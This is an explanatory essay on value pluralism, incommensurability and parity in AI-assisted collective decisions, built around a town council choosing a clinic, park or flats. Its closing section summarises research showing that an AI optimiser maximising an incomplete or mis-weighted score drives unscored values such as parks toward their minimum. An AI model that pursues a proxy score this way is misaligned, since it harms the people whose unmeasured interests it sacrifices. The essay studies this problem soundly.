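# Preserving plural values when AI systems inform collective decisions

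## What does it mean for values to be plural, and where does AI enter a collective decision?

A collective decision is a choice that binds every member of a group, such as a budget, a policy or a rule for allocating school places. Councils, hospitals, companies and governments now make some of these choices with help from artificial intelligence (AI). The software may score the options, learn from people's ratings, summarise what the public wrote or answer a decision-maker's questions. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes optimising a metric, a number used to compare options or judge results, as central to most current approaches to AI. People usually care about more than the metric covers, and the decision can end up ignoring what it leaves out, even if nobody chose to ignore it.

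Philosophers have long disagreed about whether all values reduce to one basic value. Value monism is the view that they do, and value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values. A system that compares options by a single number is easier to reconcile with monism than with pluralism.

A town council might own an empty site next to a bus station and have money for one project. It could build a clinic, a park or forty flats. The clinic would catch illness earlier in a district where people wait weeks for an appointment. The park would give children somewhere to play and old people somewhere to sit, in a part of town with hardly any trees. The flats would take forty households off the housing waiting list. Whichever the council picks, its choice will bind residents who opposed it, those who never heard about it and those who have yet to move in.

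Not every collective decision is democratic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes democracy as a method of collective decision-making in which participants are in some sense equal at an essential stage. Families, clubs, firms and states can all make decisions this way or in other ways.

### Metrics and proxies

The council will probably want numbers to compare its three proposals. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a metric as a mathematical function that quantifies a specific criterion. The council's criterion might be better health in the district, and its metric might be the number of residents who live within fifteen minutes' walk of a doctor. If the council confuses the two, it can no longer ask whether the metric suits its purpose.

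Walking time to a doctor is a proxy, a metric that stands in for something harder to measure. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a presentation in which Rachel Thomas calls every metric a proxy for what people really care about. One of her examples is the number of students a teacher has taught, which doesn't measure what those students understood. "Every" is probably too strong, because if the council cannot spend more than £4 million, it needs to know the cost in pounds itself. The council does need proxies for health and neighbourliness, and *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives some reasons why. Whoever builds the proxy has limited time and money, and the outcomes that matter may arrive too late to measure. The council votes in the spring, while a clinic's effect on heart disease may take a decade to show.

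More precise measurement does not close that gap. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) distinguishes whether an assessor can produce reliable numbers from whether those numbers measure the right thing. For example, a surveyor could time every walk to the site to the second and still learn very little about anyone's health.

### One basic value or several

Suppose a councillor says that only well-being matters, and that the council should build whatever produces the most of it. Whether she is a monist depends on what she means by "well-being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that the word may be shorthand for a group of things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. A theory that rests on such a word may be monist in name only. A real monist has to name a single thing. Hedonists try to do this by claiming that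 pleasure is the only basic value, and that friendship or knowledge matters because it leads to pleasure.

Almost nobody denies that there are several values at the level of everyday choice, a mild position known in the encyclopedia as non-foundational pluralism. Even a monist can agree that clinics, parks and homes are all good, and add that each is good because it contributes to one more fundamental value. Monists reject foundational pluralism, the claim that no single value underlies the rest. Judith Jarvis Thomson, one of its defenders, argued that whenever we call a thing good, we mean that it is good in some particular way. On her view, a good fountain pen and a good logic book do not share a property of goodness.

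Monism predominated through the history of philosophy, according to the philosopher Blum, though only a few contemporary authors defend it. Much of the debate is about whether different values can be measured on the same scale. The council does not have to wait for the debate to be settled, because a monist can separate the standard that makes a choice right from the procedure people should follow in choosing. She may believe that one value determines which project is best and still tell the council to consider health, green space and shelter one at a time, because people who concentrate too hard on a single goal sometimes fail to achieve it.

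### Plural values, disagreement and divided power

People also use the word "pluralism" for disagreement within a population, and for the political ideal of spreading power among many groups. A system can support pluralism well in one of these senses while doing nothing for it in the others.

Plural values, in the philosophers' sense, can make a decision hard even for one person. A councillor with the only vote might want sick people to get treatment, children to have green space to play in, and families to have their own homes, and have no option that achieves all three. Colleagues who shared all her values would face the same difficulty.

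Disagreement needs at least two people, but it can arise even when only one value is at stake. Two hedonists may disagree over the site because they expect different results from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that moral disputes often stem from beliefs about non-moral facts, as when people differ over the death penalty because they differ over its effects. One councillor may oppose the clinic only because she thinks the hospital down the road is about to expand, and she may drop her opposition if she learns that it is not. More information would not settle other disputes, since two councillors who agree on every fact may still rank shelter and green space differently.

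Political pluralism is a position about institutions. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the view that diversity benefits a democratic society, combined with support for distributing power among diverse groups. In the town, that might mean the tenants' association, the health board and the people who look after the parks each get a seat on the planning committee. A resident can want this without having a view on how many basic values there are. She may want it because she doesn't trust one office with all the power.

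Even careful researchers mix these meanings. Sorensen and colleagues built a language model that lists the values, rights and duties bearing on a situation. They introduce value pluralism through two people who decide differently in the same situation because they value different things, but later adopt the philosophical definition, which contrasts many values with a single "super-value". Mixing the two meanings can mislead a designer. For example, a voting app might record every resident's favourite project exactly but record none of their mixed feelings. A model that lists a dozen values for each project might have learned them all from one social group.

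Value pluralism differs from relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines the main philosophical version of relativism as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgments is not universal, but relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group of persons. That view is about the status of moral judgments, whereas value pluralism is about how many basic values there are. A relativist could hold that each society has exactly one supreme value. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998), held that values are both many and objective. He rejected the attitude that treats kindness and concentration camps as matters of taste, like coffee with or without milk. He thought the number of human values was finite ("let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26") and that a person with enough imagination could understand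 why someone else would pursue any of them. He could understand a value without approving of it, and he thought that in extreme cases one might have to go to war against people who lived by other values.

People can disagree about a question that has a right answer, so moral disagreement does not by itself imply relativism. The term "descriptive moral relativism" makes the two look closer than they are, because philosophers use it for the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morals. John Mackie used the variety of moral codes to argue that there are no moral facts, but even he acknowledged that the variety does not directly imply that conclusion. Supporters of dispersed power may think that some of the groups with a share of it are plainly wrong. Most philosophers reject the inference from relativism to tolerating such groups, though many people assume that relativism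 is what justifies it.

### Four points of entry

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the field as the study of procedures that turn individual inputs, such as votes, preferences and judgments, into collective outputs. AI can enter this process at several points, and the council might encounter it at four of them before the vote.

AI may first enter the decision by scoring the options. The planning department enters each project's cost, the population nearby and the likely number of users, and the software predicts how many emergency hospital visits each project would prevent per pound spent. The clinic comes first, the park scores fairly well because people who walk more stay healthier, and the flats come last. Even if the predictions are accurate, the park's shade and the security of a permanent home count only so far as they keep people out of hospital.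 Similar software can score people. If the council builds the flats, it must choose forty households from a list of several hundred, and a tool that ranks them by predicted need applies one idea of need to them all.

In another kind of system, the objective comes from the public. The council shows residents pairs of designs for the site and asks which they prefer. Developers train a model on the answers until it can predict which design people would choose from pairs that nobody has yet compared. The council can then use this model, usually called a reward model, to pick among thousands of computer-generated layouts. The model contains a formula that no official wrote down, and that formula depends on who answered and how the developers combined the answers.

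Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems fit to averages by default, and that supervised systems, which learn from examples that people have labelled, mostly remove variation by taking majority votes. For example, if half the residents rate the park five out of five and the other half rate it one, the average is three, the same as for a park that everyone found middling. With majority votes, a park that 51 of 100 residents prefer to the clinic gets the same label as a park that all 100 prefer.

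AI may also enter a decision by processing public comments. Suppose two thousand residents send in written comments, more than any councillor will read, and a language model condenses them to two pages or drafts a statement that most residents might endorse. Even if the model ranks no options, it influences the vote by shaping what the councillors believe the town thinks. It may leave out a complaint that three people made, whatever its merit. The number of comments received is also a poor measure of whether anyone listened to them. Thomas's presentation quotes Duke Redbird, an Indigenous elder, as saying that the organisers of one consultation "just wanted to check off a box" and had, in his view, disregarded the participants' work.

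On the eve of the vote, a councillor pastes the meeting papers into a chatbot and asks what she should do. It recommends the clinic and gives four reasons. The AI is acting as an adviser, and she is free to ignore it. Researchers who study such advice want to know whether people rely on it when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), an analysis of that research, reports that the measures come mostly from classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, in which the user either accepts or rejects the AI's suggestion. There may be no correct answer to whether a clinic is better than a park, as there is to whether a scan shows a tumour. If there isn't, a high score on such a test is little guide to whether the councillor should trust the advice. The same analysis lists people's ability to contest or change the AI's assistance as under-explored.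 The councillor would need that ability if, for example, the four reasons left out the housing list.

The systems also use one another's outputs. The score and the summary go into the meeting papers, and the chatbot draws on both. A value left out of the scoring will also be missing from the advice, unless a resident's comment, a councillor or the chatbot itself adds it back.

### Standpoint

One resident of the town uses a wheelchair. The map shows the site eighty metres from the bus station, but she knows that the pavement between them tilts towards the road, the only dropped kerb is on the far side of a junction, and the lights change before she has finished crossing. She notices at once that the drawings for the park show gravel paths. The architect, who walks, chose gravel because it drains well.

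A standpoint is a social position that shapes what a person can notice and know, as well as what they want. Surveys are good at measuring what people want. This resident may rank the clinic, the park and the flats exactly as the average resident does, but she can point out that the walking-time figure is wrong for her and that the clinic as drawn would be hard to reach for some of the patients who need it most. Someone who walks could also learn this, and another wheelchair user might miss it, but she encounters the problem every time she takes the bus.

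The American philosopher John Dewey defended democracy partly on these grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that experts may know best how to solve collective problems but still need the public to tell them where the problems lie. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp similarly observe that people assessing AI systems often miss an impact because they were not looking in the right place.

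In the council's case, the scoring software has no column for the tilt of a pavement. The paired designs let the resident register her choice but not her reason for it. A written comment could convey the reason, provided the summary keeps a point that only one person made. The chatbot is unlikely to mention the kerb unless the papers mention it or the councillor thinks to ask who would have trouble getting to the site.

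## Why might values have no common scale?

The council could add a column to its scoring software for the tilt of the pavement. Someone would then have to decide how many points a level pavement is worth, and how many of those points would make up for a longer wait to see a doctor. Adding up points this way makes sense only if one unit can measure health, access, shade and shelter, and many philosophers think no such unit exists.

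Values are incommensurable if they share no common unit of measurement. People can sometimes rank options without one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast even if nobody can say how much better. Hard choices are more troubling because neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good. Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams, Elizabeth Anderson and Martha Nussbaum argued for incommensurability mainly from the nature of particular goods and obligations. More recent work focuses on the structure of hard choices and on an argument about small improvements that Joseph Raz, Ruth Chang and others have put forward.

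### Goods that get in each other's way

Berlin thought that genuine goods conflict with one another. In *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, which comes from his 1958 lecture on liberty, he calls it a commonplace that political equality, efficient organisation and social justice leave room for only a modicum of individual liberty. Justice can also conflict with generosity, and public loyalties with private ones. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* he goes further and calls a world in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent", so more money or cleverer institutions would not bring it about. For example, no reform of the courts would let a judge both impose the full sentence a guilty man deserves and show him mercy. Berlin's short credo of 1994, which the magazine Persuasion quotes, adds the example of a person who learns that he has an incurable disease and is no happier or freer for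 knowing it. Berlin accepted that people have to trade some liberty for some equality, but he thought that every such choice might involve an irreparable loss.

A monist can accept all these conflicts. Someone who cares only about pleasure still can't spend the same evening at the opera and at a friend's dinner table, and the town's money would run out even if well-being were the only thing that mattered. John Stuart Mill used conflict as an argument for monism. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he argued that if there were several ultimate principles of conduct, the same act might be right under one and wrong under another, and people would need a more general principle to decide between them. For Mill, that principle was happiness. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that people already tend to fall back on the general happiness when the rules of everyday morality conflict.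 On this view, a councillor torn between telling residents an alarming truth and sparing them worry should ask which course would make people happier overall.

Mill's argument gives us a reason to want an umpire, which is weaker than a reason to believe one exists. He and Sidgwick also had trouble keeping to a single value. Mill thought that some pleasures were higher in quality than others, and Mason (2023), in *Notes to Value Pluralism*, allows that Mill may have meant the higher and lower pleasures to be distinct basic values. Chang uses Mill to argue that even a single value might have qualities too different to compare. Sidgwick concluded that duty and self-interest rest on different basic principles, neither reducible to the other, and that they can conflict. Berlin's examples therefore do not refute monism, but Mill's and Sidgwick's difficulties show how hard it is to maintain consistently.

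### Regret after the right choice

In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Williams argued that conflicts between obligations resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who believes both that a bus leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten can check the timetable and give up one belief without regret. Suppose instead that she has promised to attend her daughter's concert, and a friend needs driving to hospital. Even if she is right to drive the friend, the promise still counts for something. She will regret breaking it, and she may owe her daughter an apology.

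In *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, Blum lists this kind of reasoning among the arguments for pluralism as the Argument from Rational Regret. A person who takes £20 when she could have had £10 has nothing to regret, because the larger sum contains everything the smaller one offered. But if someone can reasonably regret a choice she knows was right, the rejected option must have offered something the better one lacked. If the council is right to build the clinic, the parents who wanted the park have still lost a place for their children to play, and a shorter wait for the doctor does not replace it.

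James Griffin, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the feeling of regret without denying that the options can be compared. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. Nothing she gained can replace it, yet she easily compared the two. Thomas Hurka adds that such regret may be rational. The example is a good reply to anyone who treats regret as proof that a choice was hard, but it is a weaker reply to pluralism, since a pluralist may say that the taste of chocolate was a separate good.

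Monists can also explain regret by noting that the same good can go to different people. Suppose the council can pay for a day at the seaside for one of two schools, and it picks the larger school. A hedonist would approve but could still regret the choice, because the pleasure of the children who went does nothing for those who stayed behind. Fives (2024) finds another gap in Williams's argument. Even if obligations do conflict, Fives argues, that alone does not explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that another reason has defeated. The parents' regret is good evidence that the park mattered, but much weaker evidence that no scale could include both the park and the clinic.

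### Goods valued in different ways

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson thinks that calling something good is roughly saying that it is rational to value it. To value something, on her view, is to have a favourable attitude towards it that can stand up to reflection. These attitudes differ in kind, as when a person loves her mother, respects a rival and admires a painting. Anderson argues that there may be no good reason to compare the overall value of things that people value so differently. She thinks that if a comparison would serve no practical purpose, the judgment that one thing is better than the other is neither true nor false.

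Some comparisons seem pointless to her, such as ranking every work of art in the world by its intrinsic aesthetic value. Others would spoil the choice; someone with a free Sunday afternoon, for example, ought to follow their mood. Her most serious example is a person who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. In ordinary moral thinking, we ask what this person owes to her mother and what she owes to her friend. Calculating which relationship has more total value would overlook both obligations.

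Raz makes a related argument about marriage. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is partly because refusing to exchange companionship for money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He does not say that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason. He thinks such a person has merely chosen another kind of life.

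Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. She replies to Anderson that people sometimes need to make the comparisons Anderson calls pointless, and that few choices are like a free Sunday. For example, a museum with a limited budget has to decide which paintings to buy. She also argues that two goods can be compared without sharing a property, so the difference between a mother and a friend does not by itself rule out comparison.

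Chang's first reply applies especially to public bodies. The council must vote, so comparing the clinic and the park has an obvious practical purpose. Anderson's example of the mother and the friend is still useful to the council. If it owes housing to certain families, that obligation is a different kind of consideration from the enjoyment people would get from a park, and a councillor who converts both into points may forget the obligation.

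### Choices in which every option is wrong

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes two questions about a decision. The "obvious question" is what to do. The "tragic question" is whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares the total gains and losses from each option, helps with the obvious question. Nussbaum argues that it does not help people ask or answer the tragic question, and that it often hides a tragedy by making the obvious question seem like the only one.

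Suppose every resident is entitled to a safe home and basic medical care. The council will then wrong somebody whichever project it builds, even if it builds the best one. Nussbaum thinks facing this is valuable because it leads people to ask how to arrange society so that such choices come up less often. Councillors who admit they have failed the families on the housing list have a reason to ask why the town had money for only one project. An economist might reply that this is just another obvious question, with its own costs and benefits. She would be right, but she would have to think of asking it, and a table with a clear winner wouldn't prompt her to.

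Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum*, gives a deeper utilitarian reply. Nussbaum's theory of justice requires a society to bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each of several central capabilities, such as bodily health, emotional attachment and play. She holds that extra amounts of one capability cannot make up for a lack of another, and she connects this with incommensurability. Stein points out that Nussbaum's theory still demands some trade-offs. A society may not sacrifice basic emotional health to give people plentiful job opportunities, but it must give up emotional health above the threshold if doing so would bring people up to the threshold for employment. In Stein's view, this is a scale on which everything below a threshold outranks everything above one.

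Stein finds incommensurability in Nussbaum's theory only where the competing claims are on the same side of the threshold, and there she offers no principle for choosing between them. The town's homeless families and its untreated patients may both be below their thresholds. Her theory then implies that the council will wrong one group or the other, but gives it no way to decide which to help. Stein also complains that the theory could require a society to spend enormous sums on people who would gain very little from them.

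A tragic choice can involve just one value. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Both options put the same kind of good at stake, and they may be equally bad. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls such dilemmas symmetrical. Nussbaum's tragic question is worth asking even if all values have a common scale, so tragic choices are weak evidence that values lack one.

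### The small-improvement argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between leaving for England to fight with the Free French and staying with his mother, who needs his help to go on living. Different values favour the two options, and most readers find it hard to say that either is better. They might conclude that the options are equally good and that he could toss a coin. The small-improvement argument is meant to rule out that conclusion.

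1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. Now suppose that a friend offers the student a slightly safer crossing to England. Joining the Free French by this route is A+, and A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is still not better than B. A slightly safer boat does not settle whether he should leave his mother.
4. If A and B had been equally good, anything better than A would also have been better than B. Since A+ is better than A without being better than B, A and B were not equally good.

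A is neither better nor worse than B, and the two are not equally good. By contrast, if two bags of flour balance exactly on a pair of scales, an extra spoonful in one of them will tip the scales.

Raz's own example was a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where slightly improving the legal career does not make it better than the musical one. Chang gave the argument its name. R. Duncan Luce had already published a version of a similar argument about preferences in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa with the idea. The fourth step follows from the ordinary logic of words like "better", so critics usually attack the first or the third.

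Perhaps the student just does not know which option is better. Someone looking at two sealed jars of coins may be unable to tell which holds more, even after a coin is added to the first, but one jar may still hold more than the other. Likewise, there could be an exact ranking of the student's options that he can't discover. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl instead defend complete comparability on the basis of language. On this kind of view, it is a matter of logic that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.

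The problem with the comparison is that we can settle the question about the jars by opening them and counting. Even if the student could see exactly how each of his possible futures would turn out for himself, his mother and France, he might still have no idea what to do. A defender of the reply could say that he still doesn't know how much his mother's need weighs against the fight for his country. That may be so, but it is hard to imagine how he could find out.

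A more serious possibility is that the council lacks information. The clinic and the park may look hard to rank only because nobody has estimated how many patients would use the clinic, and the council should find that out before deciding that the choice is hard.

### Vague comparisons

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, offers a different explanation, which is that "better than" is vague in the same way as "bald". Some men are clearly bald, others clearly are not, and for some in between it is neither true nor false that they are bald. One of Broome's examples is a government that must decide whether to preserve a stretch of rainforest or open it to commercial exploitation. He imagines a long row of possible projects, ordered from those with enormous economic benefits to those with almost none. Projects at the top are better than preserving the forest and projects at the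 bottom are worse, but for some in the middle there may be no definite answer.

Raz would say that for projects in this zone, it is false that exploitation is better and also false that preservation is better. Broome replies that the zone would then need perfectly sharp edges. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. For a project near the upper edge of the zone, it is false that preservation is better. If the edge were blurred, it would be neither true nor false that the project is better. But by the collapsing principle, it would then be true that the project is better, so the project can't be in a blurred area. The same reasoning applies to every project near the edge, so a tiny reduction in benefits would turn "this project is better than preservation" from true to false,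 with nothing in between. Broome finds this implausible.

Broome supports the principle with a story about Canberra, where suburbs are named after great Australians. A committee has to choose between two candidates for a suburb's name. It decides that the claim that the second is greater than the first is false, but that the claim that the first is greater than the second is not false. Broome thinks the committee should obviously name the suburb after the first, and that this could not be so obvious unless the first really was greater.

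On Broome's account, it is neither true nor false that one option is better than the other anywhere in the zone. He connects this with Amartya Sen's idea that people may be able to weigh different considerations only roughly. Sen was writing about weighing the good of different people, but the same method can work for different values. Suppose the council scores the clinic 8 for health and 3 for community life, and the park 4 for health and 8 for community life. Health gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and community life gets 1 − *w*. The clinic's total is then 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*, and the park's is 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*. The clinic has the higher total if *w* is more than about 0.56.

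If the councillors agree only that *w* should be between 0.4 and 0.7, the clinic wins at some acceptable weights and the park wins at others. Adding a small garden might raise the clinic's score for community life to 4. The clinic would then win whenever *w* is more than 0.5, but the park would still win at some acceptable weights. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, even though each exact weight produces a complete ranking. With a large garden and a café, the clinic might score 6 for community life and win whenever *w* is more than a third. That includes every acceptable weight, so the council could say that the clinic was definitely better.

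Several philosophers reject the collapsing principle. In *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), Erik Carlson calls it dubious. In *Borderline cases and the collapsing principle* (2014), Elson argues that it leads to a contradiction if there are borderline cases and has nothing to apply to if there are none. Wlodek Rabinowicz also doubts Broome's argument, and in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* he builds a model in which vagueness and incommensurability can coexist. Constantinescu takes Broome's side in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (2011). Broome admits that his view leaves a puzzling sharp boundary between projects for which "better" is true and those for which it is not quite true, but he accepts this as the lesser of two evils.

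These objections weaken Broome's proof more than his conclusion. He hoped to show that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and it now looks doubtful that he succeeded. People can still prefer to explain hard choices by vagueness because that explanation is simpler. Everyone already accepts that words like "bald" are vague, and if vagueness also explains the student's predicament, we don't need to introduce a new relation between options.

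### Parity

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their achievements are too different for them to be exactly equally creative. Chang thinks the two can still be compared, though most people would conclude that they can't.

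Chang asks us to imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. This last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, since Mozart is better. She then claims that when two things are very different, a small change in one respect cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before. We can therefore work back up the series one sculptor at a time, and Mozart remains comparable with each of them, including Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is better and they are not equal, some fourth relation must hold between them.

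This reasoning resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, yet taking away enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's series relies on vagueness in a similar way, because "comparable with" is also vague. Chang knew of the danger and argued that her case was different. Henrik Andersson questions the same step in *Parity and Comparability*. The case for parity is weakest here, since the small-improvement argument can show only that the familiar relations don't hold. Showing that another relation holds instead requires the series of sculptors, or something like it.

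Rabinowicz describes parity more simply. One option is better than another if it would be unreasonable not to prefer it. Two options are on a par if people can reasonably prefer either one. If the clinic and the park are on a par, a councillor may reasonably prefer the clinic and a colleague the park, even if they agree on every fact. Chang adds that when the usual kinds of reasons don't settle a choice, people can create new reasons by committing themselves to one option. The student who stays at home can make his mother's care his own project, which gives him a new reason to stay.

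A single score for each option cannot show that two options are on a par, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues, with a mathematical proof, that parity is also incompatible with giving each option a range of scores, such as 60 to 80 for the clinic and 55 to 85 for the park. Rabinowicz leaves open whether a list of several numbers for each option could represent parity.

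### What follows for a collective choice

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, had applied similar doubts to public planning in the 1920s. He asked whether planners should save coal by making people work harder. The answer depends on whether water or solar power will develop in time, and on how much people today should worry that a later generation might freeze for lack of fuel. Neurath saw no single unit in which planners could measure the alternatives. He wanted them to describe each plan in kind, giving the amounts of coal, labour and housing involved, so that people could compare whole plans and choose. His opponent Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without market prices could not rationally tell whether they were wasting resources. Mises had identified a real problem, but prices cannot fully settle Neurath's question, because people who are not yet born cannot bid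 for coal.

Neurath's claim is about planning, and many public choices are easier than his, even when they involve plural values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pluralism alone does not entail incommensurability, and Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, similarly calls real moral dilemmas a possible but not a necessary consequence of it. Whether a choice is hard depends on how the particular options compare. The council may find the clinic hard to compare with one park but clearly better than another that floods every winter.

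If two options are on a par, the council can still make a justified choice. On what the economist Sen calls maximisation, a choice is justified as long as no other option is better. This rule can go wrong over a series of decisions. Suppose the council plans a park, switches to a clinic that is on a par with it, and later switches to a slightly smaller park that is also on a par with the clinic. Each switch seems reasonable, but the town ends up with a worse park than the one first planned. Broome thinks that a person may change her mind in this way if she repudiates her earlier choice, and that she is in a puzzling condition only if she endorses both choices at once. A council with a new majority might well repudiate the old plan, but a council with the same members has more to explain.

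Parity also affects how we should state a rule that many people find obvious: if one plan is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else, it is better overall. Economists and philosophers often say "not worse" instead of "at least as good", but the philosopher Brian Hedden shows that the two are not equivalent. An option on a par with another is not worse than it, but not at least as good either. Hedden argues that the "not worse" version of the rule produces circular rankings and must be false.

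In a made-up example, a council is rehousing two households. For each household, a river flat and a hill house are on a par. Adding a balcony to the flat or a garage to the house would improve that home slightly, but not enough to make it better than the other.

| Plan | First household | Second household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | River flat with balcony | Hill house |
| 2 | River flat | River flat with balcony |
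| 3 | Hill house with garage | River flat |
| 4 | Hill house | Hill house with garage |

For the first household, plan 1 is better than plan 2, because it adds a balcony, and plan 3 is better than plan 4. For the second household, plan 2 is better than plan 3, and plan 4 is better than plan 1. In each comparison, the better plan is not worse for the other household. A rule that ranks one plan above another when it is better for one household and "not worse" for the other therefore ranks each plan above the next and the last above the first. A planning tool that followed this rule could recommend switching plans endlessly, and each switch would appear to be an improvement.

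The council can still use a metric, because people can often compare options in one respect even if they cannot compare them overall. For example, it could estimate which project would prevent the most emergency hospital visits per pound. The answer would be useful as long as nobody mistook it for a verdict on the whole choice. Over time a group may start to care about the number instead of the things it stood for. C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, and it is a separate danger from the lack of a common scale.

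The council may combine several scores into a total, provided its members understand that they are choosing the weights. If they give health a weight of 0.6 in the earlier example, the original clinic beats the park by 6 points to 5.6. If they give it 0.5, the park wins by 6 to 5.5. If the meeting papers show only the totals, residents who would have objected to the weight will not know that the council chose one.

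## What happens when one number stands for everything that matters?

A council that publishes its weights can still weight only what it has measured. Suppose it asks planning software to divide next year's budget to get the highest possible score, and the score covers health and housing but not parks. Software that is good at raising the score will move money out of parks, even though nobody told it to damage them, because every pound spent on parks could raise the score if it went to health or housing instead.

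### Leaving a value out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem mathematically. A person wants to improve the world and has to work through an AI agent, which the paper calls a "robot". The state of the world is a list of attributes, and the person is better off whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The person gives the robot a score to maximize, which depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise it.

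If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher than that, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that is in the score and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

The lowest possible level might still be tolerable, so this result alone does not show that anyone is harmed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a stronger result. If an uncounted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push welfare below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the person chose to count. This holds only if every extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, because each extra unit of the counted attributes helps less while the uncounted ones keep shrinking.

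Suppose the town has 12 units of money to divide between health (*a*), housing (*b*) and parks (*c*). True welfare is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as an amount grows and falls without limit as the amount nears zero. The council's score is ln *a* + ln *b*.

| Health | Housing | Parks | Score | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
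| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

An equal split is best for the town. Moving to the second row raises the score by 0.45 and lowers welfare by only 0.25, which a busy official might not notice. Moving from the fourth row to the last raises the score by 0.03 and lowers welfare by nearly 3. The smallest gains in the score come with the largest losses in welfare, and a person would probably have stopped searching for them long before the software did.

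The town in this example has a single true formula for welfare, as a monist would want, so the damage doesn't depend on values being incommensurable. It does depend on diminishing returns, because if welfare were *a* + *b* + *c*, every division of the money would give a total of 12, and the town would lose nothing by underfunding its parks.

The starting point matters too. If the town had begun by spending 2 on health, 2 on housing and 8 on parks, its welfare would have been 3.47. Raising the score would then have improved welfare until spending reached the equal split, and reduced it after that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a simulated recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the score. Overall benefit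 rises at first, so anyone who evaluated the system in its early months would have called it a success, but benefit then levels off and falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

### Counting everything at the wrong rate

The obvious repair is to add parks to the score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether that would be enough, taking up Neth's criticism that the earlier model considered too narrow a range of scores. A simplified score might include everything people care about and still get the relations between those things wrong.

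In Cross and colleagues' model, the agent's score rises with every attribute that people value, but the agent may trade one attribute for another at a rate that people would reject. The agent ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another, but some of these options may be terrible. Cross and colleagues prove that even the worst of them gets the highest possible value under some score that rewards every attribute. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and is scored on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some scores that reward both, it would serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether.

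This proof shows that bad scores exist but, as Cross and colleagues point out, not how likely anyone is to end up with one. In the town's case, the council would have to be very careless. If it counted parks at half their proper weight, the highest-scoring division would be 4.8, 4.8 and 2.4, and welfare would fall from 4.16 to 4.01. Spending on parks would fall to 0.01 only if the council counted them at about a six-hundredth of their proper weight. In this example, at least, a rough guess at what parks are worth protects them far better than leaving them out of the score.

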